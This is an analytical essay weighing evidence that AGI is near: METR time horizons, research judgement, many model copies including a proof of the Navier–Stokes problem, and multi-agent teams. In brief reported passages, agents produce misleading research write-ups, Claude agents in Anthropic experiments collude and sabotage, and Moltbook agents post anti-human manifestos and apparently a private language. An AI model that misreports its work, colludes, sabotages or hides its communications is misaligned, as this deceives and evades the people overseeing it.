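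However, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the jump from Opus 3 to Sonnet 3.7 less impressive than it looks. The later gains fall outside this range, so this objection does not apply to them.

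### Tasks of judgement and real work

Models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that required judgement. One task was to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers. The staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

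Results from inside the labs are mixed as well. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Agents evidently lack more than judgement, since some of the engineering is still too hard for them.

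In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that forecasts based on METR's measure greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He compares them with data OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's tasks, using the length of task that AI completes successfully 80% of the time. For the same models, the forecast lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the leading model in September, an extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, while Naam's comparison implies an OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes.

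These figures are a good reason not to read METR's horizon as the length of job that a company can safely hand over to an AI. But the 80% standard makes the gap look especially large. Some real assignments are badly described or impossible, an objection that Naam also addresses. If a quarter of tasks at every length were impossible, no AI could reach 80%. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a horizon of roughly two hours at 50% reliability, which is much longer than 12 minutes but still far below METR's figures for the best models.

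### Is judgement the real bottleneck?

Anthropic argues that AI can speed up research greatly without good judgement. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is now very good at this. Anthropic estimates that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it were 5% and AI did everything else instantly, research could go up to 20 times faster, by Amdahl's law. METR estimates that Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast while people there still chose the directions.

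But the share of time a decision takes is a poor measure of how much depends on it. Suppose a lab has enough chips for 100 large experiments a year, and 20 of them lead to improvements if it chooses well but only 5 if it chooses badly. Choosing badly then loses the lab three-quarters of its progress, however fast AI writes the code. If the experiments are small enough for the lab to run 1,000 instead, it finds 50 improvements at the same success rate even when it chooses badly. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest for small experiments with quick results, and weakest for decisions about how to use months of computing power on a new model.

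Labour for carrying out experiments could have been the bottleneck even at companies rich enough to hire more engineers. They did hire, but people take time to find and train, and large teams are hard to coordinate. Agents avoid some of these problems, but they also produce more results for people to judge. The misleading write-ups in Epoch AI's test suggest that checking results could become a bottleneck before choosing research directions does.

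For full self-improvement, AI would need its own research judgement. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be a skill that AI will eventually learn, as it learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles. The improvements in choosing next steps and designing tests support this. But people can tell within seconds whether an explanation of a joke makes sense, while it may take months to find out whether a research direction is good. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but it is hard to apply when success is slow to appear or poorly defined.

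Companies may be able to get around this by using old research. Anthropic's 129 detours come from sessions whose outcome is known, and a company could train a model on thousands of such decisions instead of only testing it on them. But the records would not show what would have happened if the researchers had followed a different direction. Anthropic accepts that more data and computing power might not produce what separates a great researcher from a competent one.

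So far, AI seems to be acquiring judgement more slowly than coding skill, and neither side has evidence that its judgement will stop improving or that it will catch up with its coding. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check.

Passing a shadow evaluation would be much stronger evidence that AGI is near than a high share of AI-written code. Suppose agents had a 20% chance of passing one by mid-2026 if AGI is within five years, and a 4% chance if it isn't. With a likelihood ratio of 5, a pass would have raised a 20% estimate that AGI is within five years to 56%. A failure lowers it only to about 17%, because agents would probably fail in 2026 even if AGI were less than five years away.

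## Many copies of one model

Kirgis and colleagues gave each research question to a single agent. A company with enough chips could have put a thousand copies of the same model on each question, since copying a trained model is little harder than copying a file. Many people expect such copies to achieve together what one cannot, but they use "many copies" to refer to three different mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What the copies share | When it happens |
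|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Changes to their parameters | Training |
| Parallel attempts | Nothing, until someone keeps the best result | Use |
| Written work | Notes, code and partial results | Use |

### Averaging what each copy learned

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and pioneer of neural networks, thinks that averaging gives digital minds a decisive advantage over brains. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes his description of the procedure:

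1. Identical copies of a model run on different hardware.
2. Each copy reads different data.
3. Each works out how it would change its own parameters to absorb that data.
4. The copies exchange these proposed changes and take the average.
5. Every copy applies the average, so they are all identical again.

Suppose one parameter is 0.50, and three copies calculate changes to it of +0.04, −0.01 and +0.03. The average is +0.02, so the parameter becomes 0.52 in all three. Each copy has now learned something from data that only the others processed.

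Copies of a model with a trillion parameters exchange on the order of a trillion bits this way. A spoken sentence carries about 100 bits, according to *Hinton living with alien beings*, a set of notes on one of Hinton's talks. One exchange is therefore as large as 10 billion sentences, which would take about 1,600 years to say at one every five seconds. Hinton compares the copies to a thousand students who each take a different course and all end up knowing what was taught in all thousand. The comparison with speech is somewhat unfair because bits measure the size of a message, not how much the receiver learns from it, and a single sentence can give a mathematician the idea for a proof.

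Averaging normally happens only in training. Once a company releases a model, its parameters usually stay fixed, so when one copy works out how to fix a customer's program, the other copies don't get any better at it. A single copy could also learn everything that averaging teaches by reading all the data itself, though that would take far longer. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton uses averaging to explain why GPT-4 and Gemini could learn thousands of times more than any one person. Averaging helps explain how today's models came to know so much, but it isn't new, so it is not a sign that AGI is closer than it was in 2023.

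### Keeping the best of many attempts

Copies can also work separately on the same problem. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 10% chance per attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 65%.

But copies of one model have the same gaps in ability. Suppose another model has no chance of solving half of the problems, because they need a technique it hasn't learned, and a 20% chance per attempt of solving each of the rest. Its average success rate per attempt is also 10%, but it can't solve more than 50% of the problems, however many attempts it makes.

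| Attempts | Solved with independent attempts | Solved with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 50% |

Copies of the same model tend to fail on the same problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. The model solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. If it had had an independent 29% chance of solving each problem on every run, eight runs would have been enough to solve 94%. Epoch AI then tried ten of the unsolved problems another 100 times each, and the model solved none of them. Newer models are much better at mathematics, so the percentages are out of date, but they illustrate how quickly the gain from rerunning the same model can shrink.

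Using different models helped only a little more. All the runs Epoch AI had collected from several developers' models together solved 57% of the problems. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model did, probably because it was the only one that could search the web.

A model that is very unlikely to solve a problem in one attempt can still solve it given a huge number of attempts. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model has a 50% chance of getting each step right, so it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. A hundred attempts would probably all fail and make the problem look impossible, but 10,000 would almost certainly include a success.

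With repeated attempts, the average failure rate across many problems falls more slowly than the failure rate on any one of them. If each attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success, about seven more attempts always halve the chance that every attempt fails. On a benchmark, however, the easy problems are solved first and the nearly impossible ones remain. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that these very hard problems determine how fast the average failure rate falls. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that each halving of this rate then multiplies the number of attempts needed by a fixed factor. If the factor is four, halving the failure rate four times takes 256 times as many attempts.

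All of this assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer. Without a reliable check, a common method is voting, which works badly when copies make the same mistakes. *OPE* (2026) drew 256 answers to each question from a small DeepSeek model. The chance that at least one was right kept rising with more answers, but on difficult questions most of the answers converged on a few wrong ones.

Even different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The vote did worse partly because it included weaker models, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Copies of a single model would presumably agree on their mistakes even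 more often.

A company could split its computing power among many copies of a model, or give it all to one agent and let it think for longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares the two options in a simplified mathematical model with equal computing budgets. In the cases it plots, parallel attempts do better when the correlation between their errors is 0 or 0.2, and longer thinking does better when it is 0.5 or 0.8.

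### Leaving work for later copies

Copies can build on one another's work if they write it down. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler from scratch in early 2026. Each session began with no memory of the earlier ones, so Carlini told the copies to keep detailed progress files. A copy claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task, and deleted the file after merging its code. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the copies produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux, a very large program. The project cost just under $20,000.

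The extra copies helped more when the work could be split. While the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, each copy could take a different one. But compiling the core of Linux was a single task. All 16 copies ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they achieved no more than one copy would have. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler handle the rest. Each copy then looked for faults in different files.

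The copies could do the programming, but a person had to work out how to divide the problem among them. Carlini spent most of his effort on the copies' working environment, including the tests, because a faulty test would lead Claude to solve the wrong problem. Even so, new features kept breaking old ones near the end, and he concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what the model could do.

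### 10,000 agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The most impressive result so far from many copies of one model is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The question was one of seven problems with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid starting at rest can develop a singularity under a smooth outside force.

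OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company organised the work:

1. On September 1 it began giving the open Millennium problems, and some easier ones, to separate groups of agents. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite.
2. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, found a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.
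3. OpenAI's staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used the coding agent Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof, 88 hours after the first agents had started.
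6. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and to verify it.

If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years. The true figure is probably lower because some agents joined later. The groups tried opposite answers and different approaches in parallel, and they used written work they were given, including the Euler solution and Codex's summaries. Partway through, OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained version of the model, but it does not describe the copies averaging what they had learned from the problem.

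Mathematical proof suits this way of working because a computer can easily check even a proof that was extremely hard to find. If thousands of agents fail, or all make the same mistake, the company loses only computing power. One correct proof is enough because Lean can verify it, whereas a vote would favor a wrong answer shared by the other 9,999 agents. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out, but that is far less work than checking the whole proof.

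The agents also started from a good idea. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's work relied heavily on a strategy by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one with a singularity, but the outside force in their solution was not smooth enough for the prize problem. Finding a smooth one was the main remaining step. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who had used OpenAI's tools in related work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, has asked whether OpenAI's model benefited from their drafts. According to the article, OpenAI denies seeing the work but cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its tools improved its models.

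It is hard to tell how much the number of agents mattered. The Euler solution took about 5,000 agent-hours and Navier–Stokes took up to 176 times as many, but the model was also new, much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and improved during the work. OpenAI has not published what 100 or 1,000 copies of the same model would have achieved on Navier–Stokes in the same time. Without that comparison, the result is clearer evidence of the model's mathematical ability than of what each extra copy adds.

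### Schmidt's million researchers

Schmidt applies the idea of many copies to AI research. In the interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he imagines a company with a thousand excellent researchers switching on an AI research agent. In his scenario, the copies need no pay, housing or personnel department, so only electricity limits their number, which he puts at "maybe a million". The company has clear metrics for whether each new system is better, and progress speeds up sharply. *Counting AGIs* quotes a similar prediction by Dario Amodei that the computers used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, forming a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

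A million copies is a realistic number. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the AI hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run a million superintelligent copies with 6% of its computing power. Neither estimate measures how much useful research the agents would do.

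Running so many agents would be expensive. OpenAI said that an effort like the one on Navier–Stokes would have cost a customer $15 million, Live Science reports, which is at least $17 per agent-hour. At that price, a million agents running day and night would cost about $400 million a day. OpenAI's own costs were lower, an estimated several million dollars for the whole effort, and prices will probably fall. But the agents would still need chips, and Schmidt estimates that each gigawatt of data centres costs about $50 billion.

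The copies would also compete with experiments for those chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if an AI researcher's ideas are no better than the best human's, a lab should run no copies of it and use the chips for experiments. That conclusion goes too far, because copies can also write code and find bugs, and they may need only a small part of the computing power. But if a lab's chips are already busy, new ideas help only if they are better than the ones already waiting to be tested.

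Shared blind spots are a more serious problem in AI research than in mathematics. Suppose a million copies each estimate how much a proposed experiment would improve the next model. If the correlation between their errors were only 0.01, averaging their estimates would be about as accurate as averaging 100 independent ones. If the correlation were 0.5, it would be about as accurate as averaging two. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that identical agents tend to reason along similar lines, so using a mixture of agents would help.

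Some research also has to happen in order. If each of ten week-long experiments depends on the result of the one before, the project takes ten weeks no matter how many copies work on it. A lab could save time by running the experiments for every possible result in advance, but with two possible results at each stage, it would need 1,023 experiments instead of ten.

In Greenblatt's model of research, adding a million researchers to a thousand would make research about 45 times faster with the same chips. If a million AI copies duplicated so much of one another's work that they were worth only 10,000 extra researchers, research would be about 3.7 times faster. Either would be a dramatic change, so Schmidt's argument does not require a million copies to be worth a million people, but the copies must produce good ideas that the company's staff would not have had.

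The labs are still far from Schmidt's scenario of a thousand agents for each researcher. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for each human workday, which is roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. Its agents also need a lot of help from people. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

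### Copies as evidence

Any software can run in many copies. A million calculators can do a million sums at once, but they still can't write a novel. Companies would run many copies of a useful model whether AGI was near or decades away, so the likelihood ratio for this sign is close to 1. Copying matters much more for what would happen after AGI arrives, when a company could soon turn one capable system into thousands.

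A steady gain from each added copy would be more informative, especially on tasks that no program can check. To measure it, a lab could give the same open research question to teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of one model, and have experts grade the results without knowing which team produced them. The lab would also have to compare each team with a single agent given the same total computing power, since otherwise the gain might come just from the extra computation.

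The existing evidence is discouraging even for tasks that can be scored automatically. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared four agents working in parallel with one agent on four tasks. The four agents did better on three tasks, by 21% in one case, but no better on the fourth, which was an AI research task. On the task with the 21% gain, their best score improved by only 1.2% over the second half of the budget. A much larger team, such as 10,000 agents, might do better.

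Suppose there is a 30% chance that, by the end of 2027, a lab will show steady gains on open research questions as it adds copies of a model, up to 1,000, if AGI is within five years, and a 5% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio would be 6, so this result would raise a 20% estimate that AGI is within five years to 60%.

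## Agents coordinating with agents

Agents coordinate when they divide a task, exchange messages and combine their results. Copies of a model that each try the same problem alone are not coordinating, even if someone later picks the best answer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes communication (passing messages) from coordination (directing who does what). People or agents can do the directing.

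| Form | Who divides the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | People, in advance | Sumner's translation of Bun, with separate copies for writing and reviewing |
| Lead agent with helpers | One agent, during the task | Claude's Research feature |
| Peers | The agents, among themselves | The copies of Claude that wrote Carlini's compiler |

A fixed pipeline requires the least of the AI, because a person has already decided how to split the job. A lead agent has to split a job it has not seen before. Peers also have to agree on the split, notice when one of them is stuck and settle disagreements with nobody in charge. Many systems mix these forms. For instance, Carlini's copies picked their own tasks, but he wrote the rule for claiming them.

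### How a lead agent works

Claude's Research feature answers complicated questions by searching the web. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the version that used the Claude 4 models of 2025. One test was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500.

1. The lead agent plans the research and saves its plan in a separate store. Its own working memory holds 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and anything beyond that gets cut off.
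2. It creates helpers and gives each one an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover.
3. Each helper searches with its own working memory, so the pages it reads do not fill up the lead agent's.
4. The helpers send back condensed findings. The lead agent merges them and creates more helpers if something is missing.
5. A separate agent goes through the finished report and matches its claims to sources.

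On Anthropic's internal research tests, a team of agents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. When asked to find board members, the team succeeded, while a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The team also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent. On a benchmark of difficult web searches, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic acknowledges that such teams work mainly because they can use enough tokens on the problem.

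Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system delegated badly, and some created 50 helpers for a simple question. When the lead agent asked only for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one helper studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The company's engineers fixed this by adding delegation rules to the lead agent's instructions, such as using one helper for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research.

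### OpenAI's five levels

One reason people cite coordination as a sign of AGI is a scale that OpenAI showed its staff in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists its levels:

| Level | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve problems at a human level |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions |
| 4 | Innovators | Help with invention |
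| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an organisation |

Fortune (2024) pointed out that the term AGI appears nowhere in the levels, so it is unclear which one would count as AGI. The top level, Level 5, does not require several agents, since a single system might do all of an organisation's work. It may also come too late to serve as a sign that AGI is near. Genewein and colleagues informally describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. AI would reach Level 5 after AGI if the level means doing the work of a large organisation, but might reach it well before AGI if a five-person web shop counts.

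### AGI as a network

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general intelligence could first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone, and calls this "patchwork AGI". In the paper's example, one agent finds market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, another runs code to analyse trends, and a lead agent combines the results into a financial report. The argument depends on four premises, each of which is open to challenge.

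**Agents have complementary skills.** Current AI is uneven, so one agent may be good at what another does badly. But a network cannot use a skill that none of its members has, and even models from different developers tend to fail on the same problems. In the financial example, the agents differ mainly in their tools, and one agent with all of those tools could probably write the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people could supply missing skills, and would still count the network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and gave people only narrow tasks.

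**Agents can split a large task into parts that a single agent can do.** This works for the financial report because the news and the figures are separate. It works badly when each step depends on the one before, or when the hardest thing is deciding how to divide the task.

**Agents can find and understand one another easily.** Tomašev and colleagues point to shared standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent. A standard can ensure that a message arrives in a readable format, but it can't make the assignment clear, as Anthropic's helper agents showed when researching the semiconductor shortage. Tomašev and colleagues accept that if agents remain costly to deploy, the network will stay sparse and general intelligence will take longer to emerge.

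**Using many specialist models costs less than using one general model.** Businesses already choose cheaper models when they are good enough. However, general models are quickly becoming cheaper, and specialists working as a team spend extra tokens communicating. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists may still be slightly cheaper, but such a small saving might not cover the cost of coordinating them.

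Tomašev and colleagues also compare the network to a research institution, which solves problems that no single polymath could. But every researcher there already has general intelligence, so the comparison shows only that coordination can extend general intelligence, not create it. Progress since 2025 has also weakened their argument. When they wrote, most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks, and the best models' horizons are now several times longer. As single agents improve, one of them becomes more likely to reach AGI before a network does.

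### Teams against single agents

A fair comparison between a team of agents and a single agent gives both the same total budget. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) also counts the tokens the team's agents use to write and read messages toward the team's budget.

Kim and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind, testing nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: agents that never communicated, a lead agent with helpers, peers that debated, and a lead agent whose helpers could also talk to each other. The single agents and the teams had the same tools and instructions, but single agents got more steps to make up for working alone.

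| Tasks | Single agent's score | Best team's score | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (lead agent) | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (peers) | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (peers) | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (no communication) | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | 51.1% (mixed) | −2% | −15% |
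| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (mixed) | −39% | −70% |

On average, across all the tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. They did much better at financial analysis because they could study news, filings and business operations at the same time. Planning in Minecraft, a building game, had to be done step by step. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, even though looking it up was instant, and another to check an inventory every agent could already see. This left the team with less of its budget for the planning itself.

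Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and to hurt when it succeeds more often. An agent that already succeeds 90% of the time has little to gain from helpers, but working with them still adds overhead. If this holds in general, a large advantage for teams partly reflects the weakness of the individual agents, so it is questionable evidence that AGI is near.

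The rule failed its first test in customer service. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a single agent with a team of three: one that talked to the customer, one that used the database and one that advised on company policy. They ran about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers, using six models in three kinds of business. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other, trailing by 28 percentage points on average. In the two cases where the rule predicted that the team would win, it lost by 13 and 22 points. With no limit on its budget, the team at best matched the single agent in those cases, using 5.5 times as many tokens as a typical single agent.

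One bad team design may explain part of this. The agent that gave the orders never saw the specifications of the database tools, and when it ordered changes to records, the database agent carried them out exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi had planned to fix this and repeat the experiment but did not. They also note that the original 45% rule loses statistical significance under a stricter correction, and Kim and colleagues offer it only as a practical guide.

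### Why messages lose information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent has in view, and *M* the messages that agents in a team write from *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot reveal more about the answer than the notes it came from. Any conclusion that a helper can draw from the summary, an agent with the full notes could also reach by writing the summary for itself.

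They tested this on questions that require linking several facts, using three model families and five kinds of team. With a budget of 500 thinking tokens, single agents averaged 39% and the best kind of team averaged 38%. At every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, a single agent did best or was statistically tied with the best.

The inequality assumes the single agent makes perfect use of all the information in its context. Real models miss facts in long or cluttered text, so a team can do better by having each helper read a small part carefully. This helps explain why Anthropic's team did so well at finding hundreds of names across many web pages.

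### How errors spread

When agents work as a team, one agent can build on another's mistake. If five agents work in sequence and each does its part correctly 90% of the time, the whole job is right only 59% of the time. If a lead agent catches and corrects half the mistakes at each step, the figure rises to 77%. A single agent can also build on its own early mistakes, but it still has access to the reasoning behind them.

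Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents never communicated and 4.4-fold in teams with a lead agent. These figures are estimates of the extra computing work that coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. Single agents failed 53% of the time on average, and teams whose agents never communicated failed 63% of the time, about 1.2 times as often. After allowing for other differences between the teams, Kim and colleagues found no significant effect of this error growth on success.

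Studies of failed runs suggest what goes wrong. *MASIF* (2026) describes work by Cemri and colleagues, who examined 1,642 records of teams built with seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares from an earlier version of that work, based on just over 200 records:

| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The task or the agents' roles were badly specified | 42% |
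| The agents misunderstood or worked against each other | 37% |
| Nobody checked the result properly | 21% |

These shares are rough because one failed run can have several interacting causes, as *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not prevent all of these failures, since even a group of capable people can fail badly if it is poorly organised.

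Agents that serve different people have further problems. Schmidt's example of building a house would need such agents, because the buyer and the contractor want different prices and have reasons to keep secrets from each other. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes failures that arise only between such agents, and notes that an act can be loyal to one party and a failure for the other. Most of the controlled comparisons don't cover these cases, because all the agents in them work for the same side.

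### Who designs the team

How agents are organised can make a large difference to their performance. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 very hard mathematics problems. Agents working independently solved 35% of them, and a team of four solved 57%. A system that first explored different lines of reasoning, then had a team check each promising answer, solved 78%. On another benchmark, changing only how the same ten agents were organised raised the score by up to 13 points.

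These percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 of the 23 problems, so luck could explain some of the difference. The more elaborate arrangements may also have used more computing power. Still, the result fits the 45% rule, because a single approach often failed. Lattimer and colleagues based their design on research into how people manage people, so humans still worked out how to organise the agents.

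Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, thinks this will soon be unnecessary. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), he writes that he was wrong to expect people to design teams of agents as carefully as they build companies, because newer models organise their own teams. Mollick and Lattimer and colleagues may both be right, since a model may be able to organise a team but not yet as well as a person who has studied the problem.

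Groups without a leader are harder still to coordinate. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* reported that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as lasting peers with their own goals. Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage.

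Larger teams of agents also have more coordinating to do. If every agent talks to every other, eight agents need 28 links and 100 agents need 4,950. If one agent leads and the other 99 talk only to it, they need 99. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when agents built web applications together, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination used more tokens than sharing the work saved.

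### Inside the AI companies

Agents at AI companies now delegate to other agents every day. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Agents there also take part in Slack conversations and schedule meetings.

People still coordinate much of this work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for a person. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, according to Wilmers and colleagues, so staff build tools to monitor the agents instead. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Agents that could coordinate the work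 themselves would probably wait for people less often, although the company may want people to approve some steps for safety.

### Moltbook

The most famous case of agents apparently organising themselves is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They formed communities, debated whether they were conscious, founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Some also appeared to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity."

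People were behind much of it. The security company Wiz found that the site's database was unprotected and that about 17,000 human accounts ran its claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The same flaw let anyone post as any agent.

Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents acted without prompting. The software behind most of the agents wakes them on a regular schedule, but a person can prompt them at any time. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, which suggests a schedule. Gaps of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 15.6 hours have the same average but give about 1.7, which suggests that a person was prompting the agent.

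| Value | Interpretation | Share of 9,838 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Acting on a schedule | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Prompted by people | 54.8% |

The site went offline for 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall, as would be expected if people were actively running them. Li also traced six viral themes, and none clearly began with an agent acting on a schedule. Four accounts had produced 32% of all comments.

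The method is imperfect, since a bad internet connection can also make an agent's timing irregular. But other evidence supports its results. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites a finding that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, when people there were awake to prompt their agents.

Even agents that ran on a schedule were following human instructions. Their owners wrote files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026). The site supplied another file, a checklist that agents downloaded and carried out at regular intervals. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in the site's files with changes in the agents' behaviour and found that agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist.

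Zerhoudi and colleagues also found little real interaction in 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. In 85.6% of conversations, no reply received a reply, and 91.4% of agents that posted never returned to their own threads. Only 3.3% of interactions went both ways, compared with 22 to 60% on human social networks. By this section's definition, the agents communicated but did not coordinate, because they seldom divided a task or built on each other's work.

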